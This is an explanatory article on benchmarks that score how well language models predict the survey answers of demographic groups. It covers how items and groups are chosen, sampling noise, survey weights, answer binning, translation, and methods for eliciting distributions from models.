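# Benchmarks that test whether language models predict the survey answers of demographic groups, and how they score accuracy

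## What these benchmarks measure and where they came from

Since 2022, researchers have tested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can predict how people answer opinion surveys. They take a survey that people have already answered, describe some of those people to the model (a Republican over 65, say, or a Polish woman with a degree), and ask it to predict their answers to a question. They can then score the predictions against the recorded answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, people and scoring rules that others can use to test a new model.

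### One item and its answers

In March 2017, Pew Research Center (2017), a US polling organisation, asked American adults whether the National Rifle Association, a gun lobby, has too much influence over gun laws, too little, or the right amount. A question like this, its fixed answer options and the way they are presented make up an *item*. Here, Pew randomly varied the order of "too much" and "too little" and always put "the right amount" last. Of all respondents, 44% said too much, 15% too little and 40% the right amount, while 2% gave no answer (the total is 101% because of rounding). These shares are the *response distribution* for all respondents.

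The percentages are calculated from separate records, one for each respondent. Pew's gun survey covered 3,930 adults, according to the Pew release that YubaNet reprinted. Each record contains the option the person chose and attributes such as age band, sex, race, education, income, religion and party. People who share one or more attributes form a *demographic group*, also called a *cell* when it combines several attributes, such as Republican women aged 50 to 64.

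To get a group's response distribution, you add up the answers of its members. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, write this as

$$D_G(q) = \sum_{h \in G} w_h F(h,q)$$

where $F(h,q)$ is the answer that person $h$ gave to question $q$ (a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others) and $w_h$ is that person's weight. The weights sum to one. They can all be equal, or they can be the survey's own weights, which correct for kinds of people who are over- or under-represented in the sample.

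Groups can differ a lot. In the same gun survey, 43% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans said the ease of legally obtaining guns contributes "a great deal" to gun violence, as Axios reported in *Where Americans agree and disagree on gun control* (2017). A model that predicts opinion well should get both percentages roughly right.

### Predicting a person and predicting a group

"Opinion prediction" refers to two different tasks. In *individual-level prediction*, the model gets one respondent's profile and has to name the option that respondent chose. In a typical example from *General Decision Models* (2026), several models predicted the answers for the same 277,500 respondent–question pairs from SocioBench, a collection of sociological survey questions, and the best configuration got 40.41% right. In *group-level prediction*, the model has to give a whole group's response distribution. For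 the NRA item, that would be something close to 44%, 15% and 40%.

*BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for behavioural science, distinguishes group-level from individual-level prediction. The group-level target is $p(y \mid c)$, the probability of each answer $y$ in a context $c$. The individual-level target is $p(y \mid x, c)$, where $x$ is the particular person.

A model that predicts Pew's NRA percentages exactly gets a perfect group-level score for American adults. If the same model has to predict individual answers, given only that each respondent is an American adult, the best it can do is predict "too much" every time, which is right for 44% of people. The same percentages can therefore produce a perfect score on one task and a rather poor-looking score on the other. Only more information about each person would improve the individual predictions.

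*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found, on the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, that models reproduce a group's spread of answers far more easily than they predict individuals' answers. *BehaviorBench* reports that further training on human behaviour data improved two models' performance by 46% to 63% at the distribution level, but by only 4.0% to 12.3% at the individual level. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) measures how well models predict individual differences by subtracting each item's average from both the answers and the predictions, then correlating the remainders. The models predicted average answers fairly well, but the best result in one large dataset, from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a full description of each person, explained only 4.44% of the variance in the remainders.

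To predict how a person or group would answer, testers usually write a *persona prompt*, in which they describe the person or group, give the question, and ask the model to answer as that person or group would. For an individual, the model's reply is the prediction. For a group, the tester can ask for the percentage choosing each option, or can prompt the model with many personas, treat each reply as one draw from that persona's possible answers, and tally the replies. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) calls this second method the standard pipeline.

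Matching a survey's totals, though, doesn't show that a model represents the respondents accurately. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) built imaginary voters by drawing race, age, party and five other attributes separately, each from its overall distribution in a real sample, which can produce combinations that hardly exist. In the sample, 58.9% of respondents favoured Joe Biden in 2020. The imaginary voters came closer to that figure (56.6% to 58.0% over ten runs) than personas copied from the actual respondents did (55.6%).

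A third question, easily confused with both tasks, is what opinions a model expresses when the prompt doesn't tell it whom to imitate. Santurkar and colleagues found that, without a persona, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its choices tended to match the most common views of liberals and moderates. A model with such lopsided defaults could still predict Republicans' answers accurately when asked to. In the same tests, naming a group in the prompt moved most models closer to that group's answers, but only modestly, and the models still did better on some groups than on others. A published figure for a model's "alignment with Republicans" could therefore measure either its default opinions or its ability to imitate Republicans, depending on whether the prompt mentioned them.

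### From silicon samples to OpinionQA

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave the idea of using a language model in place of survey respondents its current form in *Out of One, Many*. They used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running US election survey. For each human respondent, they wrote a short first-person backstory in the style of "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white." They then recorded how likely GPT-3 was to complete "In 2016, I voted for" with each candidate's name. They called the set of simulated people a *silicon sample*.

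The backstories were there to solve a problem. GPT-3 learned from internet text, and the people who write on the internet are not a fair sample of voters. But the overall vote splits into two parts:

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

Here $V$ is the vote and $B$ the backstory. Argyle and colleagues took $P(B)$, the mix of people, from the ANES, so the model only had to supply $P(V \mid B)$, the vote given the person. If the model's estimates of $P(V \mid B)$ are accurate, averaging them over any population's mix of backstories gives the correct vote distribution for that population. Later benchmarks test whether these estimates are accurate, and for which questions and people.

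The silicon sample predicted votes fairly well. It gave Mitt Romney 39.1% in 2012, against 40.4% among the human respondents. It gave Donald Trump 43.2% against 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% against 41.2% in 2020. Individual simulated votes matched the reported votes in 85% to 89% of cases. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans but 53% to 62% for pure independents, where guessing between the two candidates would be right 50% of the time. The backstories included party and ideology, which largely explains why agreement was high for strong partisans and low for pure independents.

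Argyle and colleagues looked for a property they called *algorithmic fidelity*, which concerns patterns across groups. They wrote that it does not imply that a model can simulate a specific individual.

Santurkar and colleagues widened the range of questions the following year with OpinionQA, a dataset covering 1,498 Pew items and 60 US demographic groups. They described it as a probe of model behaviour and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matches a group perfectly also reproduces its prejudices, and a model that is easy to steer towards any group's views might reinforce echo chambers.

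Others have since used OpinionQA's approach for optimisation despite the warning, and one result gives the warning some support. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, compared three models with the World Values Survey for 63 demographic personas in the United States, Poland and China. They then trained the Polish model, Bielik, on the five personas it had matched worst, all of them American. Its error on those five fell by 16.8%, but the personas it matched worst after the training were all elderly Chinese.

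### Who uses the scores

Argyle and colleagues proposed that survey researchers use silicon samples before running a survey, for example to try out question wordings or decide which relationships deserve a proper study. Silicon samples are attractive largely because surveys are expensive. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026).

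In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) at Pew tested whether AI could replace survey respondents. They found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The simulated respondents also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion in its own surveys (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*).

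Market researchers have been more enthusiastic, perhaps because they often need less from a simulation. A company choosing between toothpaste ideas mainly needs to know which one people like best. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method that the consultancy PyMC Labs developed with Colgate-Palmolive. Across 57 surveys about new products, the method reproduced the human ranking of purchase intent about 90% as reliably as people reproduce their own. That is a good result for ranking products, but it is little evidence of whether the model would correctly predict Black adults' views on policing. Some in the industry also have doubts. Researchers at Prolific, an online survey platform, compared simulated answers with those of 996 Americans and concluded that simulation suits exploratory work but should not replace measurement, according to Research Live's article *Synthetic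 respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

A third set of users, including Czolgowski and Iyasele, wants models that serve people with many different views. They use the scores to find the groups that a model misrepresents, and have no interest in replacing surveys.

### Accuracy without a correct answer

All these users want to know how accurate the model is, but the NRA item, unlike a factual question, has no correct answer. On that item, 44% of people said one thing and 40% said another. "Accurate" can only mean close to what some person said or close to how some group divided, and the tester has to choose which. The human figures are also estimates from a sample, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points for Pew's gun survey. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) asks why we should trust the online panel when simulated and real samples disagree.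 That seems too sceptical for a benchmark whose stated aim is to predict the panel's answers, but it is a fair question for anyone who reads the score as a measure of how well a model predicts public opinion.

The other difficulty is that demographics only partly determine what people think. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression on ten datasets of people's ratings of texts, for example how toxic a tweet is, to see how much of the variation the raters' recorded characteristics could explain. They explained at most 10.6%, and under 5% in seven of the datasets. These figures are for ratings of texts, so they don't carry over directly to survey answers. For comparison, the same analysis explained 72% of the variation in 2012 presidential votes, but it included political attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, and few survey items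 are as predictable as a vote.

The gun-access item shows that a large gap between groups can explain only a small share of the variance. If we reduce the answers to "a great deal" and anything else, and assume equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, 29% of people overall say "a great deal", so the variance is 0.29 × 0.71, or about 0.206. Each party is 14 points from that average, so the variance between parties is 0.14², or about 0.020. Party therefore explains just under 10% of the variation, despite a 28-point gap. Knowing someone's party also doesn't change the best guess about their answer, since most people in both parties chose something other than "a great deal". A model that didn't use party would lose no accuracy in predicting individuals' answers, but it would be badly wrong about both groups.

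Hu and Collier also tested how models' predictions vary with the importance of personal characteristics, using 21 ANES questions, each with two sets of characteristics. The more variance a regression on those characteristics explained, the more the models' predictions explained. One of the best models captured 81% of what the regression did, but where the regression explained less than a tenth of the variance, the persona often did nothing to improve the models' predictions. (The regression ignores interactions between characteristics, so they can probably explain more than it shows.) A benchmark's score therefore depends heavily on which questions it includes.

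The tester first chooses items and groups, then gets predictions from the model, as single answers or percentages, and scores them with a measure that suits the task. The next step is to set baselines and ceilings. On the NRA item, for example, you would get 44% by looking up Pew's total and ignoring everything about the respondent. It makes sense to compare the result with another model's, or with a score from a different benchmark, only after these steps, and the other benchmark's items may have been much easier to predict.

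## Choosing the survey questions and the demographic groups

Anyone turning an existing survey into a benchmark has to choose which questions and respondents to keep. Those choices can make the same survey an easy test or a hard one.

### The main benchmarks

OpinionQA comes from 15 surveys that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a pool of about 10,000 people from randomly chosen US addresses, many of whom answer repeated surveys. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the respondents into 60 groups, each defined by a single attribute such as age or religion. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset mainly for training models, from 3,229 items in other surveys of the same panel. They tested the trained models on OpinionQA and on 133 items from the General Social Survey. A different organisation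 runs that survey, so testing on it shows whether the training carries over to another style of question.

Other benchmarks cover more countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combined 2,203 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys with 353 from the World Values Survey to make GlobalOpinionQA, in which the only groups are countries. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) used the same wave of the World Values Survey but kept the individual records. It has over 20 million examples, each of which pairs one person's attributes and a question with that person's answer.

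*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also works with individuals. It starts from 481,629 respondent records from the International Social Survey Programme, which covers one subject a year, such as religion or work. The default version uses only 500 respondents for each of ten subjects, who answer 46 to 60 items each, for a total of 277,500 respondent–question pairs.

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) puts 20 existing datasets into one multiple-choice format and draws two test sets from them. SimBenchPop has 7,167 cases in which the model predicts the answers of a dataset's whole sample. SimBenchGrouped has 6,343 cases about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. About half of SimBenchPop comes from opinion surveys, and the rest includes gambles, moral dilemmas, general-knowledge questions and ratings of jokes.

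*Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) introduces LLM-S³, which has two tasks. In one, the model fills in attitudes missing from individual records. In the other, it generates a whole population from only that population's overall statistics. In *MindVote*, Mao, Tao and Wang collected polls from Reddit and from Weibo, a Chinese social network, instead of using surveys.

| Benchmark | Source | Items | Groups or attributes | Countries | Target |
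|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 15 surveys of Pew's American Trends Panel | 1,498 | 60 groups, one attribute each | US | Group |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Pew Global Attitudes, World Values Survey | 2,556 | Country only | Many | Group |
| WorldValuesBench | World Values Survey | 239 | 42 demographic questions | 64 countries or territories | Individual answers, which its builders pooled for scoring |
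| SubPOP | American Trends Panel, General Social Survey | 3,229 for training, 133 for testing | 22 groups, one attribute each | US | Group |
| SocioBench | International Social Survey Programme | 555 | Over 40 attributes per person | More than 30 | Individual |
| LLM-S³ | 11 datasets in four sociological domains | — | Individual records or population statistics | — | Individual and group |
| SimBench | 20 datasets | 7,167 and 6,343 cases | Whole sample, or one attribute | Over 130 | Group |
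| MindVote | Reddit and Weibo polls | 3,918 (1,959 before translation) | Users of each platform | Not recorded | Group |

### Which items to keep

When all groups answer an item similarly, a model can do well for every group by predicting the national result. If 31% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans give some answer, predicting 29% for both is off by two points. On the gun-access item, where the parties differ by 28 points, predicting the midpoint for both is off by 14 points for each.

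Santurkar and colleagues kept nearly all the questions for their main tests, but to test whether models can imitate a group on request, they picked 500 questions on which 22 groups often disagree. Some later papers use only these 500 and still call them OpinionQA. Hu and colleagues similarly ranked questions for SimBenchGrouped by how much the answers varied between groups and prioritized those with the most variation.

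Picking the questions with the largest gaps between groups makes the test harder for a model that ignores the persona, as intended, but the score then no longer estimates how well the model would do on an ordinary survey. Part of any observed gap is also due to chance, so some of the chosen questions will have gaps that look bigger than they are, and the model will lose marks for failing to predict noise. Ranking the questions by gap size on one half of the respondents and scoring the model against the other half would avoid this second problem.

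*Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* suggests using benchmark results to find the attitudes that have a detectable statistical link with people's recorded attributes, and simulating those. That seems sensible for someone planning a simulation, but choosing test questions this way would make the model look more accurate than it is.

Builders also have to edit the questions they keep. Santurkar and colleagues dropped questions whose wording depended on an earlier answer, and rewrote others so that they made sense alone. Suh and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite questions, for example turning an entry in a list of religious objects into "Do you have a cross for spiritual purposes?" Respondents saw the original wording partway through a questionnaire, where earlier questions can influence later answers, so a model that sees only the edited question is answering a slightly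 different one. These edits are mostly small, so they probably explain little of a typical model's error.

### How small a group can be

A group's recorded answers come from a sample, and small samples are noisy. Say 44% of some group would answer that the NRA has too much influence. If we question $n$ of its members at random, the standard error of the share we find is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.44 \times 0.56}{n}}$$

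If 44% of a demographic group would choose an answer, the standard error for a random sample of 50 people from that group is 7.0 percentage points, and 95% of samples would give a figure between about 30% and 58%. With 500 people, the standard error is 2.2 points and the range is about 40% to 48%.

Even a model that predicted a group's true percentages exactly would get an imperfect score when compared with a sample of that group. On the NRA item, the total variation distance between its prediction and the sample (half the summed absolute differences between the two distributions) would average about 0.08 with 50 respondents and 0.02 with 500. For comparison, the best model on SimBenchGrouped averaged 0.18. With groups of 50, sampling noise could make up a good part of a model's measured error.

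The noise also differs between groups in the same benchmark. Suh and colleagues estimated it by resampling the recorded respondents and measuring how much the new samples' answers differed from the original ones. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the answer scale. On OpinionQA, the average distance was 0.013 for people aged 65 and over and 0.043 for people who had not finished high school. A model that predicted both groups equally well would therefore appear to do worse on people who had not finished high school.

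Samples of religious minorities are especially small. According to Suh and colleagues, Hindus made up 0.9% of one of the Pew surveys in OpinionQA, Muslims 0.7% and atheists 0.6%. The survey had 2,596 respondents, so if those shares are unweighted, the groups contained about 23, 18 and 16 people. Santurkar and colleagues included all three among the 22 groups they used to test whether models can imitate a group.

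Hu and colleagues required at least 300 people per group in SimBenchGrouped, which brings the standard error in the NRA example down to 2.9 points but excludes small groups. The 15 surveys in OpinionQA had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents, so a group needs to make up 12% of the smallest survey, or 3% of the largest, to reach 300. SimBenchPop has looser limits. Its questions about gambles average 17 responses each, and one task about number patterns averages ten. With ten people, the standard error in our example is almost 16 points.

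Individual-level benchmarks can work without a minimum number of respondents per group, because they score each person separately. SocioBench averages only 13 to 20 respondents per country on each subject. When Wang and colleagues doubled and then quadrupled the number of respondents, one model's average accuracy changed by only about 0.1 percentage points. This suggests that the overall average is stable, but a figure for one country on one subject would still depend on fewer than two dozen people.

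### Survey weights

Ignoring a survey's weights can shift the target by several points. For example, graduates might make up 70% of the sample but 35% of the population. If 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else support a policy, unweighted support is 54% and weighted support is 47%. A model that correctly predicts 47% would be penalized if the benchmark used the unweighted figure.

Santurkar and colleagues used Pew's weights, and Hu and colleagues applied weights where they could, for example to the European Social Survey. Durmus and colleagues divided the number of people in a country who chose an option by the number who answered, without weighting. Zhao and colleagues used a small test set for their own experiments that was even less representative of any real population. They combined up to six continents, two kinds of residence and four levels of education, and for each item drew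 five people from each of the 46 combinations that had enough respondents. As a result, Oceania counted for three quarters as much as Asia when they pooled the answers.

Weights make the target less biased but noisier, because a few people with large weights can sway the result. If the weights $w_h$ sum to one, the sample is about as informative as an unweighted one of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_h w_h^2}$$

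Pew's gun survey had 3,930 respondents, but its margin of error of 2.8 points is what you would expect from a simple random sample of about 1,225. If the same ratio holds within groups, a group of 500 gives the precision of a simple random sample of about 156, and the standard error in the NRA example rises from 2.2 to 4.0 points. A tester who sets a minimum group size should probably apply it to $n_{\text{eff}}$ rather than the head count.

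Some samples don't represent any wider population, and it is better to describe them accurately. For datasets from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, Hu and colleagues tell the model that it is a Mechanical Turk worker instead of asking it to predict the American public.

### One attribute or several

OpinionQA, SubPOP and SimBenchGrouped all test groups defined by a single attribute. People who simulate surveys usually give the model several attributes at once, as Argyle and colleagues did in their backstories.

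Hu and colleagues wanted to include combined groups, such as women aged 30 to 49, but left them out because combining attributes makes groups smaller and their recorded answers noisier. They concluded that a reliable test would need datasets with more participants. In OpinionQA, for example, the categories for sex, age, race and party make 160 combinations, which average about 64 people each in the largest survey. Adding education makes 960 combinations, which average about 11 people each. Because the combinations vary widely in size, many would be almost empty.

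Still, this reason doesn't seem strong enough to exclude every combined group. Sampling error depends on the number of people in a group, not the number of attributes that define it, so 300 women aged 30 to 49 give as precise an estimate as 300 Catholics. The OpinionQA items in SimBench average 5,339 responses, and if a sixth of those came from women aged 30 to 49, that group would have nearly 900. The full pool from which Hu and colleagues drew their test sets has about 1,460 groups for each OpinionQA item, far more than single attributes could produce, so it seems to contain many combined groups already.

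However, a minimum of 300 respondents would admit only the common combinations of attributes. White married Protestants would probably qualify, but young Black Republicans would not. Leaving out the rarer combinations matters because a model can predict the answers of every single-attribute group correctly and still be wrong about every combination. Suppose four equally large groups answer a question about a policy, and 70% of young women and old men support it, but only 30% of young men and old women do. Support is then 50% among women, men, the young and the old. A model that always predicts 50% is exactly right for each of these single-attribute groups, but off by 20 percentage points for every combination of age and sex.

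Real interactions are rarely that strong. But a model could easily treat a Black Republican as a typical Republican, and this would barely affect its score on a benchmark that tests only single attributes, since Black Republicans are a small share of both Black respondents and Republicans. Suh and colleagues list intersections of identities among the questions their work leaves open.

Testers can include small combined groups by correcting for sampling noise. With a simple random sample of $n$ group members, this noise adds $p(1-p)/n$ to the expected squared error in a predicted share, where $p$ is the true share. A tester can estimate this amount for each item, subtract it from the squared error, and average the results over many items. The result for any one item would be unreliable, but the average could still show whether a model misjudges the group.

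SocioBench and WorldValuesBench put many attributes into one profile, so they test combinations of attributes one person at a time. However, the average score mostly reflects the common combinations.

### Refusals, "don't know" and "neither"

Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the response distribution and compared refusal rates separately, because a refusal cannot be placed on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all". Zhao and colleagues treated "don't know" and "no answer" as missing data. Suh and colleagues kept "Refused" as an option. Hu and colleagues kept both "Refused" and "Don't know" where the survey had them.

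Keeping an option that hardly anyone chooses can make a model look better than it is. On the NRA item, a uniform guess over the three substantive options has a total variation distance of 0.18 from the truth. Adding "no answer", which accounts for 2% of responses, as a fourth option raises that distance to 0.33, because the uniform guess assigns it 25%. A predictor that assigns 0% to "no answer" and splits everything equally between the other three options has a distance of 0.18. It therefore closes 44% of the gap between the uniform guess and a perfect prediction without using any information about guns. Readers should check for options like this when a score measures improvement over a uniform guess, as SimBench's does.

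When many people don't know, dropping them causes the opposite problem. Suppose 50% agree with a statement, 20% disagree and 30% don't know. Without the last group, the distribution is 71% to 29%. A model that predicts 71%, 29% and 0% is perfect if "don't know" answers are dropped, but has a total variation distance of 0.30 if they are kept. The right rule depends on the use. A forecaster may only want to know how people with an opinion divide, but someone piloting a questionnaire needs to know that 30% of people can't answer a question.

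Answer options listed out of order can distort any accuracy measure that gives credit for near misses. Pew sometimes lists the options as "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad". If a tester numbers them 1, 2 and 3, "neither" ends up further from "very good" than "very bad" is. Santurkar and colleagues gave "neither" the value 1.5 instead, and Zhao and colleagues reordered similar items. The NRA item needs the same correction because "the right amount" always came last. Total variation distance is unaffected because it ignores order.

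### Scales and bins

Some datasets have continuous scales, which benchmark builders have to divide into answer options. In Jester, a collection of joke ratings, people rated each joke from −10 to 10. Hu and colleagues divided this scale into five bins: −10 to −6, −5 to −3, −2 to 2, 3 to 6 and 7 to 10. This treats ratings of 2 and 3 as different answers but ratings of −10 and −6 as the same answer. The bins also differ in width, so a uniform guess, which gives each bin equal probability, gives the three whole numbers from −5 to −3 as much probability in total as the five from −10 to −6.

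Fewer bins make exact matches easier. Random guessing is right 20% of the time with five options, but would be right less than 5% of the time with all 21 whole numbers. The number of options also matters in ordinary survey items, and Suh and colleagues excluded items with more than ten options.

Zhao and colleagues instead rescaled every item to run from 0 to 1, treating the steps as equal. This puts different items on a common scale, but an error of one step then counts as a third of the scale on a four-point item and only a ninth on a ten-point item. A benchmark with many long scales will therefore look easier on this measure, even if the model's predictions are no better.

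### Translation

Hu and colleagues used only the official English versions of the cross-national surveys, though most respondents didn't answer in English. They did this so that a model wouldn't score lower because of poor Spanish or Swahili. This makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether they would predict Bolivians' answers better if asked in Spanish, which most Bolivians would have answered in.

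Durmus and colleagues had the model translate survey questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers among the researchers checked the translations. Asking in Russian did not bring the model's answers closest to Russians' answers. The experiment shows that language alone didn't change whose opinions the model expressed. But the researchers didn't instruct the model to answer as a Russian would in those prompts, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether translation helps a model that has been given a persona.

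Mao and colleagues machine-translated all 1,959 MindVote polls, bringing the total to 3,918. They checked a tenth of the translations by translating them back, and native speakers rewrote 5%. The human votes are the same in both versions, so the benchmark has only 1,959 independent targets. Error bars calculated as if all 3,918 were independent could be too narrow by a factor of up to 1.4.

### What the item sets cover poorly

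The number of countries in a benchmark can be a misleading measure of its coverage. SimBench includes more than 130 countries, but of the 12,352 cases that Hu and colleagues list by country, 2,664 are about the United States, 170 about Switzerland and only 47 about China. Licensing restrictions are part of the reason. Hu and colleagues list 19 datasets that they considered but left out, 12 of them because of licensing, including the Asian Barometer. Wang and colleagues needed written permission from the archive that holds the data for SocioBench. GlobalOpinionQA covers many countries but no groups within them, and its builders acknowledge that national averages hide much disagreement.

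Mao and colleagues argue that survey benchmarks concentrate too much on politics and Western concerns. The complaint about politics isn't quite fair if politics is defined narrowly, because Santurkar and colleagues put 112 of OpinionQA's 1,498 items (7%) under "political issues", the same share as in MindVote. But OpinionQA has many more items on guns, race, gender and inequality, where party affiliation matters a lot, and hardly any on games, music, travel or cooking. A good score on it is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict which films people will like.

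MindVote fills some of that gap, but it doesn't cover demographic groups because nobody records who voted in a Reddit poll. Voters also choose whether to take part. MindVote instead gives the model facts about the platform, for example that 58% of Reddit's users are in the US. It excludes polls with 100 votes or fewer, polls whose options had no natural order, and polls that an automatic filter rated as too toxic. The toxicity filter probably removed some of the topics on which people disagree most angrily.

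None of the benchmarks whose builders describe their items in detail include open-ended answers. Wang and colleagues filtered them out, and Hu and colleagues rejected one dataset because its responses were free text. Fixed options are much easier to score, but they give the model the plausible answers. Pew often has to find those answers first by asking an open-ended version of the question in a pilot and writing the options from the replies. A model that correctly predicts what percentage of people choose each of three given options might still be unable to predict what they would say without those options.

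## Getting an answer or a distribution out of the model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. A tester has to turn those probabilities into a survey answer or a percentage for each option, and there are four common ways to do it. For the NRA item, with Republicans as the group, the prompts might look like this:

| Method | Prompt | What the tester records |
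|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | "You are a Republican. Does the NRA have (A) too much influence over gun laws, (B) too little or (C) the right amount? Answer: (" | The probabilities of A, B and C as the next token |
| One answer per simulated respondent | "You are a 67-year-old Republican man from Ohio with a degree. … Reply with one letter." | One letter for each of many different personas |
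| Many sampled answers | "You are a Republican. … Reply with one letter." | The letters from many repeats of the same prompt |
| Verbalised distribution | "What percentage of Republicans would choose each option? … Reply with three whole numbers that add up to 100." | The percentages |

### What each method requires

For token probabilities, the prompt stops exactly where the option letter should come. The predicted share for option $i$ is

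$$\hat p_i = \frac{P(\text{letter } i)}{\sum_j P(\text{letter } j)}$$

Testers can read token probabilities from any model they can run on their own computers. The method suits *base models*, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training to follow instructions. With commercial models, access to the probabilities depends on the interface. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, got them for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but some current reasoning models provide none that a tester can use. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so the probability of an unpopular option may be missing. Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer. By the time the model reaches the option letter, that working has usually led to one answer, so the letter's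 probability is a poor guide to how a group divides.

Asking for one answer per simulated respondent works with any model that follows instructions, and it's the natural choice for predicting individuals' answers. Researchers usually ask each question in a fresh conversation. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) found that 66 of 75 preprints did this, while 17 put many questions into one prompt (eight did both). The paper also tested both methods, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean respondents 30 times each. Putting all the questions in one prompt cut the cost from about $604 to $302, and the results were at least as accurate. Both methods understated how much people's opinions vary.

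Repeating one prompt also works with almost any model, but it takes many repeats to estimate the distribution accurately. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, took five samples per prompt. Even if a model's probabilities for the NRA item were exactly right, a distribution estimated from five samples would have an average total variation distance of about 0.24 from the truth, which is worse than the 0.18 for a uniform guess. With 100 samples, the average distance falls to about 0.05.

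The samples often vary too little. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), asking Llama-3.3-70B for one travel destination 300 times produced only two different answers, while asking it once for a verbalised distribution produced 35 destinations.

A verbalised distribution needs only one reply, and any model that can follow the format can give one. Testers can also ask for a separate distribution for each respondent, as Ahnert and colleagues did, and then average the probabilities for each option over the group.

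A newer kind of model makes some of these choices unnecessary. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) tests "decision models", which output only a probability for each option. To get individual answers, the tester still has to decide whether to take the most likely option or draw one at random according to the probabilities.

### The first systematic comparison

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) made the first systematic comparison of elicitation methods in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They asked five models to predict how groups such as Democrats or Black Americans answered questions about politics, values and books, mostly questions on which groups disagree. They used token probabilities, verbalised distributions and a variant of repeated sampling in which the model writes 30 answers in a single reply, such as "ABBBAAB…". The scores are average total variation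 distances, so lower is better, and a uniform guess scores 0.363.

| Model | Verbalised distribution | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | — |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | — |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Verbalised distributions were the most accurate for every model, and token probabilities did worse than a uniform guess. A lack of information about the groups doesn't fully explain the poor token probabilities. When Meister and colleagues told models to simulate a biased coin and gave them the probability of heads, the token probabilities for heads and tails were still far off, while the verbalised percentages and the written sequences of flips were much closer.

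The main fault was overconfidence, as the models put nearly all the probability on one or two options. Flattening the token probabilities afterward improved GPT-4's score from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3's only from 0.495 to 0.469.

The gap between the first two columns is partly sampling noise. Thirty random draws from a group's true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. If this noise combines with the model's other errors as independent errors do, it explains about half of the gap for GPT-4 but less than a third for Claude Opus. Meister and colleagues suggest that anyone who needs simulated respondents ask the model for percentages and then draw the answers with a random number generator.

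### Later comparisons

Later work has mostly confirmed the advantage of verbalised distributions for groups. When Hu and colleagues compared the two methods for SimBench, verbalised distributions beat token probabilities for every instruction-tuned model they tested. Many of the token-probability scores were far below zero, meaning the predictions were worse than a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues therefore used verbalised distributions for instruction-tuned models and token probabilities for base models. This is fairer to both types of model, but it makes a SimBench comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned version partly a comparison of methods.

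Ahnert and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with eight methods, ten open-weight models, four political surveys and 32 million simulated answers. Verbalised distributions gave the best group-level predictions on three of the surveys. They reduced the total variation distance by 0.22 compared with token probabilities for German voters in 2017, but by only 0.03 for American voters in 2016, which was not statistically significant. For predicting individuals' answers, however, the best method on three of the surveys was to force the model to output one valid option.

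In a small test by Kambhatla and colleagues, token probabilities from Llama-3.2-1B scored 88.3 out of 100 on OpinionQA questions, compared with 75.4 for the much larger Llama-3-70B. The score is based on the earth mover's distance. The smaller model probably scored higher just because its probabilities were flatter, which can raise the score even if the model has learned little about the respondents.

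Liu and colleagues object that a verbalised distribution may not describe how the model behaves. When they asked three models to answer as people from various countries, the verbalised distribution and the token probabilities had different most likely options on 37% of World Values Survey questions. The two methods were about equally good at picking the humans' most popular answer, but the verbalised distributions did better because their spread was closer to that of the human answers.

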